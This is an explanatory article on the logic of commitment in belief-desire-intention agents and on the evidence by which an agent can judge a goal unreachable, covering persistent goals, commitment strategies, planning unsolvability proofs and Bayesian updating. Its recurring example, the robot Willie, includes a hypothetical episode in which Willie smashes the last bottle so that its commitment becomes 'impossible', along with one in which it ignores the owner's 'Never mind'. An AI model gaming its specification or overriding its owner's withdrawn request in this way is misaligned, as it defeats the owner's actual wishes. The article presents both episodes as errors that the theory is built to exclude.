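# When should an agent judge a goal unreachable and stop pursuing it?

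## What does it mean to hold a goal until it is judged unreachable?

A persistent goal is one that an agent will not drop until it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be. An agent here is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. The term "persistent goal" comes from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who set out a logic of intention in *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987) and developed it at length in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their theory became a standard reference for belief-desire-intention (BDI) models, which describe an agent by what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do.

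### Why an agent should stick to its goals

The motivation for this idea came from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not a mixture of belief and desire. Someone who merely wants to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that desire against others. Once she intends to play, Bratman wrote, "the matter is settled", and she normally stops weighing her desires.

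Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in their survey *BDI Logics*, report two reasons from Bratman why it is rational to stop weighing options after forming an intention. First, agents have little time or capacity to deliberate at the moment of action, so they need some way to let earlier thinking guide what they do later. Second, settled intentions help them coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Suppose a lecturer intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow and has decided to drive. She packs her laptop, cancels conflicting appointments, and has no more reason to study train timetables. If she reconsidered the whole plan every hour, she would lose the time she had saved, and her hosts could not count on her. Bratman calls this resistance to reconsideration "inertia".

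Designers of artificial agents had the same problem, because a program takes time to deliberate. In *Practical reasoning agents*, Williams tells robotics students that a program may select the best intention for the world it observed, but the world may have changed by the time it finishes. Rao and Georgeff (1995) likewise link the case for building machines with beliefs, desires and intentions to limited resources for deliberation.

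According to Meyer and colleagues, agents in Bratman's theory abandon an intention when they have achieved it, when they believe it is impossible to achieve, or when they abandon a larger intention that it served.

### Willie and the beer

Cohen and Levesque illustrated both ways of getting commitment wrong with a story about a household robot named Willie, which Payne (2017) reprints in the lecture slides *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*. The owner asks Willie for a beer and Willie agrees, but twenty minutes later there is no beer. Willie explains that it intended to fetch one but decided to do something else. This robot is undercommitted, and the owner sends it back.

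The manufacturer makes the robot, Willie, more committed and returns it. The owner asks for a beer again, asks what brand it is, dislikes the answer and says "Never mind." A minute later Willie, now overcommitted, brings the beer anyway.

In the third episode, after more repairs, the owner asks for the last beer in the house. Willie fetches it, approaches, lifts its arm and deliberately smashes the bottle. When asked why, it answers that its specification requires it to drop a commitment once the commitment is fulfilled or impossible, and that smashing the bottle made this one impossible. Something has plainly gone wrong, but we need the exact definition of commitment to identify the error.

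### The definition

In words: an agent has a persistent goal that p if it chooses that p be true later, believes that p is false now, and keeps that choice until it believes p or believes that p will never be true. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reproduce the formal version, which in slightly tidied notation reads:

> P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )

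Here x is the agent and p is a statement describing the goal, such as "the owner has a beer". The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The box □ means "at every moment from now on", so □¬p means that p will never be true.

In **CHOOSE(x, LATER p)**, x is the agent and LATER p means "p is false now but will be true at some point". Cohen and Levesque wrote GOAL where Creel and colleagues write CHOOSE, but the logic is the same. Choosing is stronger than wishing because the agent has already ruled out preferences it believes can't come true.

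**BEL(x, ¬p).** The agent believes that p is currently false. Nobody can be committed to bringing about what she thinks she already has.

The **BEFORE(…)** clause says that if the agent ever stops choosing p, it must first have come to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. The clause never requires the agent to stop, so an agent that searches forever satisfies it. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) describes an agent of this kind as "fanatically" committed.

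### What it takes to believe that a goal is unreachable

Whether an agent judges a goal unreachable depends on whether it holds the impossibility belief, BEL(x, □¬p), which in turn depends on what the theory means by belief. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, explain the usual treatment. At each moment, the agent's beliefs leave open a set of ways the world might be, called its belief-accessible worlds. The agent believes a statement exactly when the statement is true in all of them. In their example, which has two such worlds, the agent believes a statement that is true in both and has no belief either way about a statement that is true in only one.

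Suppose Willie has found the fridge empty, and its beliefs allow two possible worlds. In one, there is a bottle of beer in the cellar, which Willie will find and deliver. In the other, there is no bottle anywhere and none will ever arrive. Willie believes that the fridge is empty, because that is true in both worlds, but it does not believe that the owner will never have a beer, because that is false in the first. If Willie then finds the cellar bare, only the second world remains possible, so it now believes that the owner will never have a beer, and thus that the goal is impossible.

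This is a demanding standard. A single open world in which p comes true blocks the belief, however far-fetched that world is. The worlds also carry no weights, so if ninety-nine of a hundred open worlds have no beer, Willie is in the same position as if only fifty had none. The logic cannot represent a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so it cannot express "almost certainly unreachable".

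The BEFORE clause only prevents an agent from dropping a goal too early. A separate constraint, realism, makes the agent drop the goal as soon as it believes that p will never be true (□¬p). Realism requires every world the agent chooses to be one that its beliefs leave open, and if the agent believes □¬p, p doesn't come true later in any of those worlds.

Realism also rules out the third Willie. As long as Willie is committed to delivering the beer, the beer arrives in every world it chooses. Willie believes that if it smashes the last bottle, no beer will ever arrive, so none of its chosen worlds contains the smashing. It therefore cannot choose to smash the bottle unless it has already dropped the goal, which the BEFORE clause forbids. Creel and colleagues derive a closely related result, that an agent that intends one act and always believes a second act would permanently prevent it cannot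 intend to do the second act first. Willie's excuse works only if the specification lists the conditions for dropping a goal and omits the rest of the definition. The protection covers only consequences the agent foresees, so a Willie that did not know this was the last bottle might well smash it.

An agent acting alone can drop a goal once it believes the goal is unreachable, but that belief is not enough when the agent has partners. Levesque and colleagues imagine a driver who is leading another driver to her home and realises he does not know where she lives. He can no longer have the goal of leading her there, but if he simply speeds off, she is left following a car that is going somewhere else. In their theory of joint commitment, he therefore replaces that goal with a new one, to make it known to both of them that the original goal is impossible.

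### The ways a goal can be out of reach

Although □¬p is read as "p is impossible", it strictly means only that p *will never* happen, which is weaker than saying that p *cannot* happen. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, each possible world is a single line of events with one future. Rao and Georgeff instead make each world a tree whose branches stand for the choices open to the agent. A tree can distinguish the case where no branch leads to p from the case where some branch does but the agent will not take it. Suppose a smoker is convinced that she could quit but never will. She must give up the goal of quitting if "impossible" means "will never happen", but not if it means "cannot happen". Most people would probably prefer the second reading here, which is a reason to be careful with the first.

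Goals also go out of reach for quite different reasons. Meyer and colleagues use the example of someone who intends to visit Paris next spring, and variations on that trip bring the differences out:

- Being in Paris and outside France at the same moment is *logically* impossible.
- Getting there from Sydney in one second is *physically* impossible.
- If the authorities refuse her a visa, the trip is impossible *for this agent*, while other people go on visiting Paris as before.
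- If the railway workers strike, it is impossible *with these means*, and she can still fly.
- Once spring is over it is impossible *by this deadline*. She can go in July, but going in July was not the goal.

The definition treats all of these alike, so the difference between them has to be written into p. If the agent or its designer writes p carelessly, the agent will stop at the wrong time.

The theory is least realistic about logically impossible goals. A contradiction is false in every world, so an agent of this kind believes it false from the start and can never adopt it as a goal. Creel and colleagues acknowledge the general defect, logical omniscience, which means that the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Real people can pursue a goal without knowing that it is logically impossible, as they did for centuries when they tried to square the circle with ruler and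 compass.

Whether p is reachable can also depend on whether p mentions the agent. Cohen and Levesque define intending an act as a persistent goal to have done it oneself. If Willie's arm breaks for good, Willie can no longer fetch the beer and must drop that intention. Willie may still keep the goal that the owner have a beer, because a neighbour could bring one.

A plan can fail while the goal remains within reach, and treating a failed plan as an unreachable goal is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. Creel and colleagues consider an agent that knows its action has just failed but still thinks success is possible. The agent remains committed to the goal and will be disposed to try again. The agent program in Payne's slides tests for the two situations separately. If the plan no longer works, the program makes a new one, and it stops only if the goal itself is impossible.

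Deadlines make the judgement much easier. If p includes a date, the agent only needs to know that the date has passed to believe that p is impossible. The passage of time alone never produces that belief when p has no date, because p might still come true later.

### Two other reasons to stop

Meyer and colleagues give two examples of how the traveller might learn that Paris in spring is impossible: his wife would rather spend the holiday in Spain, or he changes his mind after being invited to speak at a conference. In both cases he could still go to Paris, but he no longer wants to, all things considered. He would be dropping the goal because he lost interest in it, which is a different reason from judging it unreachable.

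The definition above has no such exit, so the second Willie delivers the beer even after the owner says "Never mind". Willie believes neither that the owner has a beer nor that the owner never will, so neither condition for stopping holds, and delivering is correct under the definition. Levesque and colleagues add a third term, q, which stands for the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may now also stop when it believes that q is false. If q is "the owner wants a beer", Willie may stop as soon as the owner says "Never mind". For a subgoal, q can be that the agent still has the larger goal, so the agent may drop the subgoal once the larger goal has gone. An expiry date can also be included in q.

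An agent needs very different evidence to judge that a goal has been achieved, is no longer wanted, or is unreachable. Willie can look at the owner's hand to see whether the owner has a beer, and can ask whether the owner still wants one. But "the owner will never have a beer" is a claim about every future moment, which Willie cannot observe. Occasionally a single event nearly settles it, such as when the last bottle breaks and no more are available. More often, the agent has a record of failed attempts and some idea of what it has not yet tried.

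### From evidence to belief

The definition states what follows from believing a goal impossible, but not how the agent should get from such a record to that belief. After setting out their account of the attitudes, Rao and Georgeff remark that it remains to be shown how an agent forms, maintains and revises them. The commitment strategies they then define (blind, single-minded and open-minded) specify when an agent drops an intention, *given* what it believes. Payne's agent program has the same gap. It calls a function named *impossible*, which takes the agent's intentions and beliefs and returns a verdict, but the slides do not include the function's code.

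Creel (2005), in a thesis also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that Cohen and Levesque meant the theory as a specification for people who design agents, not as a logic for agents to reason with. A specification may leave a component undefined, but somebody still has to build that component, and the definition constrains the result very little. Willie would satisfy every clause if it opened the fridge, saw no beer and immediately concluded that there would never be any. It would also satisfy every clause if it kept opening the same fridge for a year because it could not rule out that somebody would restock it.

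## Must the agent believe the goal impossible, or only stop believing it possible?

An agent with a persistent goal may give up only once it believes that the goal will never come true. Rao and Georgeff define a single-minded agent that may stop sooner, as soon as it no longer believes that it could succeed. The two conditions differ when the agent is unsure, though people who write about agents often treat them as one. Someone who has lost a ring on a beach may believe neither that she can find it nor that she can't.

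### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each world is a tree. A statement is *optional* in a world if it is true on at least one branch, and *inevitable* if it is true on every branch. The sign ◇ means "at some moment from now on", so "optional ◇p" means that at least one branch leads to p. In this section, such a branch is called a route to p.

The agent commits to trying some of these branches, and it intends p if p comes true on every branch it has committed to. Rao and Georgeff write this as INTEND(inevitable ◇p). The agent may still fail, because whether its actions succeed depends on the environment.

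The three commitment strategies differ only in what releases the agent from its intention:

> **Blind:** INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p) ]
>
> **Single-minded:** INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U ( BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p) ) ]
>
> **Open-minded:** INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U ( BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p) ) ]

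The arrow means "if … then" and U means "until". In words, an agent that intends p keeps intending p until the condition after the U holds. If that condition never holds, these axioms let the intention last forever.

Suppose Willie intends to bring its owner a beer. If Willie is blindly committed, it keeps that intention until it believes the owner has the beer. A single-minded Willie may also stop when it no longer believes there is a route to the beer. An open-minded Willie may stop when it drops the goal, for instance because the owner has said "Never mind." Rao and Georgeff also suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It can change its mind about what it wants, but it doesn't reconsider how to get it once it has chosen a way.

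The single-minded axiom contains the condition ¬BEL(optional ◇p), which means that the agent does not believe the goal possible. Moving the "not" inside the belief gives BEL(¬optional ◇p), which means that the agent believes the goal impossible. An agent with consistent beliefs that believes the goal impossible does not also believe it possible, so it meets both conditions. An agent with no opinion meets only the first.

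Rao and Georgeff themselves blur this distinction. They write that Cohen and Levesque's "fanatically committed" agent corresponds to a single-minded agent that is also competent, meaning that all its beliefs are true. But competence doesn't make believing a goal impossible the same as not believing it possible, because an agent whose beliefs are all true can still have no belief about whether a route to the goal exists.

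### What an unsure agent does

Willie has found the fridge empty and is standing at the top of the cellar stairs. Assume for now that Willie will take any route it finds, so "could succeed" and "will succeed" are equivalent. Its beliefs can then be in one of three states.

If Willie knows that there is beer in the cellar, every world consistent with its beliefs contains a route to the goal, so it carries on under either condition. If it knows that the cellar has no beer and that no more can come, none of those worlds contains a route, so it can stop under either condition.

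The two conditions lead to different behavior when Willie hasn't looked, so that only some of the worlds it considers possible contain a route. A Willie with a persistent goal has to go down and look, because it doesn't yet believe that the owner will never have a beer. A single-minded Willie doesn't believe that there is a route, so its axiom lets it give up at the top of the stairs.

Creel and colleagues say that an agent *allows* a statement if the statement is true in at least one of the agent's belief-accessible worlds. Willie only has to allow that it will succeed to keep a persistent goal, but it must believe that it could succeed to keep a single-minded intention. They considered the word "suspect" instead of "allow", but rejected it because suspecting something suggests that it is true in *most* of those worlds. Their logic has no operator for "most", which would have given the agent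 a rule between these two requirements.

Giving up without looking in the cellar seems silly, since looking takes a minute, but in other cases waiting for certainty would be silly. *BDI Agents* describes OASIS, an air-traffic program then being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. One of its agents chooses a landing order and an arrival time for each aircraft. It keeps to this schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order, or until it stops believing that the next aircraft could arrive at its assigned time. The main uncertainty is the wind. Each wind speed that an aircraft might meet corresponds to a belief-accessible world, and the branches in that world represent the speeds and heights at which the aircraft could fly.

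Suppose the next aircraft can arrive on time in a light wind but not in a strong one, and the scheduler doesn't know how strong the wind will be. A single-minded scheduler may reschedule once it stops believing the arrival time possible, so it can act now, while there is still time to move the other aircraft. If it had to believe the arrival time impossible, it would have to keep the doubtful schedule until it had ruled out every wind light enough for an on-time arrival.

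### When the agent has to stop

The commitment axioms, like the definition of a persistent goal, only *permit* the agent to stop pursuing a goal. The agent has to stop because of a separate requirement that its goals fit its beliefs, and the two theories state this requirement differently.

If Willie is unsure whether there is a bottle in the cellar, it can still satisfy Cohen and Levesque's version of realism by choosing, from the worlds it considers possible, only those with a bottle there. It has to drop the goal only when no such worlds remain, which is also the earliest that the definition of a persistent goal allows.

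Rao and Georgeff require *strong realism*, meaning that the agent must believe each of its goals is an option. Formally, for every belief-accessible world there must be a goal-accessible world that is the same tree, possibly with some branches cut off. Cutting branches can't create a route, so if even one belief-accessible world has no route to the beer, the goal world cut from it has none either, and Willie cannot have the beer as a goal. Under a further axiom, an agent can intend only what it has as a goal. So if Willie is unsure whether it can get the beer, it *must* give up its intention, whereas the commitment axiom alone only permits this.

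In a milder version that Rao and Georgeff call *weak realism*, an agent with a goal must merely not believe that the goal is bound to fail. If the same rule holds for intentions, an unsure single-minded agent really is free to choose:

| Belief-accessible worlds with a route to the goal | Persistent goal, with realism | Single-minded, with strong realism | Single-minded, with weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
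| All | must continue | must continue | must continue |
| Some | must continue | must stop | may continue or stop |
| None | must stop | must stop | must stop |

Strong realism also means that an unsure Willie could not have adopted the goal at all. That would rule out most searches, since people usually look for things without knowing that they are there. Willie can instead adopt the goal "Willie has looked in the cellar", since every open world has a route to it, and adopt the goal of delivering the beer if it finds one.

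Rao and Georgeff say they prefer strong realism because it lets an agent believe something is inevitable without adopting it as a goal. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent that believes something will happen must also have it as a goal, so someone who goes to the dentist believing it will hurt would have the pain as a goal. Strong realism also lets unsure agents drop a goal early, but this seems to be a side effect of solving that problem.

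A blindly committed Willie can't drop its intention until it believes the owner has a beer, and under strong realism it must believe that there is a route to that goal for as long as it has the intention. If it finds the cellar bare, it can satisfy all the axioms only by refusing to believe what it sees. Rao and Georgeff accept this, and in *BDI Agents* they describe the blind agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs that would conflict with its commitments.

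### Why "will never happen" is not "cannot happen"

We assumed that Willie takes any route it finds. Without that assumption, the two theories differ in another way. The smoker who believes that she could quit but never will must drop the goal under Cohen and Levesque's condition. Under the single-minded condition, she stays committed if she intends to quit, because every world consistent with her beliefs has a branch on which she quits. Rao and Georgeff point out that an agent with a goal "need not believe she will ever reach" it.

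So neither exit is stricter in every case. The unsure Willie must continue if it has a persistent goal but may stop if it is single-minded, and the reverse is true for the smoker.

The difference matters because what will happen depends partly on what the agent decides. If the smoker expects to give up trying, she has a reason to believe that she will never quit, and that belief releases her from the goal. Her prediction is correct, but only because she acted on it. An agent that asks whether it *could* succeed can't drop a goal this way, because its lack of resolve doesn't remove any branches from the tree.

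Optimism can similarly lead an agent to drop an intention. In what Rao and Georgeff call the "Little Nell" problem, after an example by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, an agent believes that carrying out its intention will achieve its goal, concludes that it has nothing left to do, and so drops the intention. Rao and Georgeff's agent avoids this because it believes that it will succeed if it acts on its intentions and may fail if it doesn't.

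### The same conditions in terms of probability

The logic ignores how likely each world is, but Rao and Georgeff started from a model with probabilities. *BDI Agents* begins with a decision tree in which some forks are the agent's choices and others are chance events. For each outcome of a chance fork, they make a copy of the tree with that outcome fixed, and they repeat this until only the agent's choices are left. Each resulting copy is a possible world with a probability. To get the logic, they reduce these probabilities to "believed" or "not believed", partly because good estimates are often unavailable.

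Putting the probabilities back lets us compare the two conditions directly. Let r be the agent's credence that a route to the goal exists, which is the total probability of the open worlds that contain one, and suppose that every open world has a probability above 0. The agent then believes that there is a route exactly when r = 1, and believes that there is no route exactly when r = 0. If we again assume that the agent takes any route it finds, then:

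- an agent with a persistent goal stops only when r = 0
- a single-minded agent may stop whenever r < 1, and under strong realism it must.

Neither agent distinguishes r = 0.999 from r = 0.001. An agent with a persistent goal continues in both cases, and a single-minded agent under strong realism stops in both. Since a careful agent is rarely certain of anything, it would almost never drop a goal under the first rule and almost never keep one under the second. Under a usable rule, the agent stops when r falls below a giving-up threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

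A designer could exclude one-in-a-million possibilities from the worlds the robot treats as open. That's a reasonable way to use the logic, and it makes both conditions less extreme, but the designer then has to choose a threshold for how unlikely a world must be before the robot ignores it.

A further difficulty is that a route may exist without the agent knowing which one it is. Suppose the last beer is in a safe with a four-digit code, and the lock jams for good after one wrong attempt. Willie's beliefs leave open 10,000 worlds, one for each code, and each contains a branch on which Willie enters the right digits. So r = 1, and a single-minded Willie must continue, although its chance of getting the beer is 1 in 10,000. A Willie with a persistent goal must continue too, since it might guess correctly. The agent should therefore compare the threshold with its chance of success given what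 it knows, not with its credence that some route exists.

### How agent programs write the exit

Rao and Georgeff's standard program for a belief-desire-intention agent runs in a loop. In each cycle it lists the options, selects some, adds them to its intentions, carries out an action and takes in new events. Then it removes the goals and intentions it has achieved. The last step, *drop-impossible-attitudes*, removes those that are impossible.

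They admit that no program could run this loop as they describe it, because the proofs it calls for are not computable. The systems they built store only simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if … then", so they cannot store the belief that p will *never* be true. Instead, a library of plans represents the system's options. In OASIS, an aircraft might be able to arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but the programmers included only the most fuel-efficient paths. The program could therefore find no way for an aircraft to arrive on time even when one existed.

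Another approach is to let the programmer judge whether a goal is impossible. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues present a language called GOAL in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*. A GOAL program has a set of beliefs and a set of goals. After each action, it updates its beliefs and deletes every goal that follows from them. This default is called blind commitment. The programmer can give the agent any goal, however hopeless, unless it is a contradiction or something the agent already believes.

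To make the agent stop for any other reason, the programmer has to use an action called *drop*. De Boer and colleagues' example is an agent that shops online for two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman. They wrote no rule for dropping a book that the shop doesn't have, so the agent would keep that goal however often its search failed. A programmer could add one of these rules, where B means "the agent believes" and G means "the agent has the goal":

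> B(sold_out(bratman)) ∧ G(bought(bratman)) → do(drop(bought(bratman)))
>
> ¬B(in_stock(bratman)) ∧ G(bought(bratman)) → do(drop(bought(bratman)))

With the "sold_out" rule, the agent gives up after learning that the book is sold out. With the "in_stock" rule, it may give up before visiting the shop, because it has no belief about the stock yet. This is the same problem as in the example of Willie at the top of the stairs. Under either rule, the agent also loses the combined goal of buying both books, since *drop* removes every goal that entails the dropped one, but it keeps the goal of buying Dennett's.

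In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (2002), Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues have the programmer write the failure condition into the goal. A goal has the form Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s using the plans P, and fail if f becomes true". The agent follows its plans and stops as soon as it believes either s or f is true. If it runs out of plans and believes neither, it starts them again, possibly forever.

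In their example of a hungry cat, s is "there is food where the cat is" and f is "there is no food anywhere". The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it, but a human moves the chair. The plan has failed, but f is still false, so the cat looks for another way and finds one along a shelf.

The condition f is about the present, so it is much easier to check than a claim about every future moment. It is also a weaker reason to stop, since somebody might put food out five minutes later. The programmer also has to be careful with missing information, because in some languages, such as Prolog, a program treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. A cat that hasn't yet looked around has no record of any food, so f would be true and the cat would give up before it started.

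Another goal in the same cat program, to stop being hungry, has a failure condition that can never become true, so Winikoff and colleagues have in effect made the cat blindly committed to it. If there is no food, the cat abandons its search, returns to the goal of not being hungry, and searches again.

A failure condition doesn't have to be about impossibility. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), give the example of a cleaning robot whose goal of a clean room fails if the robot has other work to do. They call an agent single-minded if it never has an active goal whose success or failure condition it believes to be true, and they prove that an agent that starts out single-minded remains so after every cycle of their program. They describe this as a practical approximation of Rao and Georgeff's idea, but it is closer to Cohen and Levesque's,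 because when the failure condition is that the goal is impossible, the agent stops when it *believes* the goal is impossible, and an unsure agent carries on.

Sardina and Padgham also distinguish being impossible from being *blocked*, which means that the agent can't currently take the next step. In their example, an agent goes to a shop for a can of soda to quench her thirst. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. In AgentSpeak, an older language, she may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst as soon as she is blocked. In Winikoff and colleagues' language, she may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. In Sardina and Padgham's language, she gives up on the soda and buys water. Having another way to quench her thirst is enough for her to switch, even if she doesn't believe that soda is unobtainable. If she has no other way, she waits.

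In one case, their program does conclude on its own that a goal is unreachable. A programmer can tell the agent to plan before acting, and if the planner finds no sequence of steps that would succeed, the goal fails. This conclusion is only as reliable as the plans and descriptions of actions the programmer supplied.

None of this helps an agent that always has something left to try. Sardina and Padgham concede that their agent may stay committed for too long if it can always carry out some plan but the plans never achieve the goal. Because the agent is never blocked, it will not stop however many attempts fail, unless the programmer has included repeated failure in f.

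## What evidence shows that a goal is unreachable?

An agent that always has another plan to try never gets stuck, so it needs some other sign that its goal is unreachable. The table ranks five such signs from strongest to weakest, with Willie as the example.

| Event | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A proof that no plan exists | Willie works out that none of its actions will ever get it into the cellar | The proof relies on a wrong or incomplete description of the house |
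| A missed deadline | The owner wanted a beer by eight, and it is now nine | The clock is wrong |
| A lost precondition | The last bottle breaks | Somebody can replace the bottle, or something else would do |
| Repeated failure | Willie has called the shop ten times and nobody has answered | The shop rarely answers, or Willie's phone is broken |
| A search that found no plan | Willie has spent a minute planning and has found no way to get a beer | Willie stopped planning too soon |

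The order is approximate. A proof comes first because it rules out every route, but a proof based on a bad description of the house is weaker evidence than a working clock. The last two can also swap places, since Willie may learn more from an hour of thorough planning than from two unanswered calls.

### Proving that no plan exists

Computer scientists have mostly studied such proofs in *classical planning*, where the agent has a complete description of the world and nothing happens by chance. The description lists facts that can be true or false, such as "Willie is in the kitchen". A *state* specifies which of these facts are true and which are false. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal is true.

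Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, show that an agent can prove a goal unreachable by finding a set of states that:

- contains the starting state
- contains no state where the goal is true
- has no way out, because every action available in one of these states leads to another state in the set.

Suppose the only beer and the only key to the cellar are both locked in the cellar, and Willie is outside. Willie can walk between the other rooms, pick up anything in the room it is in, and unlock the cellar if it has the key. Consider all the states in which the beer and the key are in the locked cellar and Willie is outside. The starting state is one of them, and the owner has no beer in any of them. Walking doesn't move the key, Willie can't pick up the key from outside the cellar, and it can't unlock the door without the key. So Willie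 can never leave this set of states, and the owner will never have a beer.

Eriksson and colleagues prove that such a set exists exactly when there is no plan. If there is no plan, the set of all states the agent can reach meets the three conditions. If there is a plan, any set that contains the start and has no way out must also contain the goal state where the plan ends.

A planner (a program that searches for plans) can find such a set by visiting every state it can reach and checking that the goal is false in each. This always works in principle if the number of states is finite, but that number doubles with each true-or-false fact used to describe a state, so thirty facts allow more than a billion states. A planner can stop searching as soon as it finds a plan, but to prove impossibility this way it has to visit every reachable state.

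A planner can avoid most of this work if it finds an *invariant*, which *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) defines as a property that every action preserves. "The beer and the key are in the locked cellar and Willie is outside" is an invariant that holds at the start and excludes the goal, so the goal is unreachable. The argument is just as short if the house has a thousand other rooms. The same paper also uses invariants that track cost to prove that no plan costs less than a given amount. If Willie had only five euros to spend, it could use such a proof to show that it can't afford any plan, even if a richer robot could.

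Short proofs don't always exist, though. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that a plan is usually short, and anyone can follow its steps to confirm that it reaches the goal. In the worst case, a proof that there is no plan may be exponentially longer than the description of the task. They study problems in which actions take time. When the description includes durations, an agent may be able to prove well before a deadline that it will miss it.

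Some planning problems also involve quantities that change continuously, such as fuel or temperature. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) notes that these problems are undecidable in general, so no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. An agent facing such a problem may never find either a plan or a proof that none exists.

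### Why "no plan found" is weaker

A planner that runs out of time has neither found a plan nor proved that none exists. Eriksson and colleagues ran a planner on 702 unsolvable tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory per task. The planner proved 212 tasks unsolvable with one method of recognising hopeless states and 223 with another, so either way it gave no answer on about 70% of them.

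A timeout can be weak evidence that a task is unsolvable. Imagine 100 solvable tasks and 100 unsolvable ones. Suppose the planner finds a plan for 60 of the solvable tasks and proves that 30 of the unsolvable ones have no plan, roughly the rate in that experiment. It then times out on the remaining 40 solvable tasks and 70 unsolvable ones. An agent should therefore lower its estimate that a task is solvable from 50% before running the planner to 40 in 110, or about 36%, after a timeout.

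The 2016 *Unsolvability International Planning Competition* had a rule to discourage programs from reporting difficult tasks as impossible. Each program had 30 minutes to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown". The organisers included some difficult tasks that had solutions, and if a program called one of them unsolvable, they disqualified it from that whole group of tasks.

Some methods look only for particular kinds of impossibility. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg, 2013) describes one with a setting, k, that can be raised to detect more unsolvable tasks, though the method then takes longer. If it detects that a task is unsolvable, the agent knows the goal is unreachable, but the agent learns much less if it detects nothing, especially when k is low.

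An agent can also fail to notice that a goal is impossible even when it has all the information needed to prove it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 50 planning tasks written in ordinary English. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and their descriptions contained everything needed to work this out. Across various prompts and agent designs, the models recognised an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts. More than half of the correct answers from models that planned without acting came from a single task, in which a robot could never pick up a ball.

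The models called a solvable task unsolvable only once in 1,440 attempts. A model's verdict of "unsolvable" was therefore strong evidence that the task couldn't be solved, but an agent would have learned almost nothing from the absence of that verdict. The researchers deliberately chose older models that weren't trained for long reasoning, such as GPT-4o, so newer systems may do better.

### When a lost precondition is decisive

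When Willie finds the fridge empty, only the plan of getting a beer from the fridge loses a precondition. A missing precondition rules out the goal only if every possible plan needs it. Planning researchers call a fact a *landmark* if it must be true at some point in every plan that works. In the locked-cellar example, "Willie has the key" is a landmark.

The agent must also have no way to get what is missing. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, builds its impossible tasks so that a prerequisite is absent and the agent can't recover it with the information or tools it has. One example is a task to make tea with no cup. If the agent could buy or borrow a cup, the task would be possible.

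Willie's short proof about the cellar, like longer proofs of impossibility, depends on the agent's description of the world. It is correct for a house with one key, but if there is a spare under the doormat, its conclusion is false even though the proof contains no logical error. The conclusion can also be false if the designer leaves out an action, as the programmers of the air-traffic system OASIS did when they omitted flight paths that wasted fuel.

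An agent can use a failed plan to find out which assumptions are worth checking. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) describes earlier work on "excuses", which are changes to the starting state or to the description of the world that would make an unsolvable task solvable. For Willie, one excuse would be that there is a key outside the cellar. Before giving up, Willie could look under the doormat or ask the owner about a spare.

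### How much each failure counts

Usually, an agent has no proof that a goal is unreachable. Suppose Willie is trying to order beer by telephone from a shop that may have closed down. Let p₀ be Willie's credence, before it calls, that the goal is reachable, and let q be the chance that one call succeeds if the goal is reachable. (This q is unrelated to the *reason* q in the theory of joint commitment.) Assume for now that the calls are independent if the shop is open, so one failure doesn't make another more likely.

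There are two ways for n calls to fail. One is that the goal is reachable but Willie is unlucky every time, which has probability p₀(1 − q)ⁿ. The other is that the goal is unreachable, in which case every call is bound to fail. This has probability 1 − p₀. By Bayes' theorem, Willie's credence that the goal is reachable should now be the first probability divided by the total:

> credence after n failures = p₀(1 − q)ⁿ / ( p₀(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p₀ )

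Suppose p₀ = 0.8 and q = 0.3. Willie's credence that the goal is reachable should fall to about 0.40 after 5 failures, 0.10 after 10 and 0.003 after 20. He starts with odds of 4 to 1 that it is reachable, and each failure multiplies those odds by 0.7, so they approach zero but never reach it.

The probability that the next call succeeds is lower than the probability that the goal is reachable, because the shop may be open and still not answer. After 5 failures, the probability that the next call succeeds is 0.40 × 0.3, or about 0.12.

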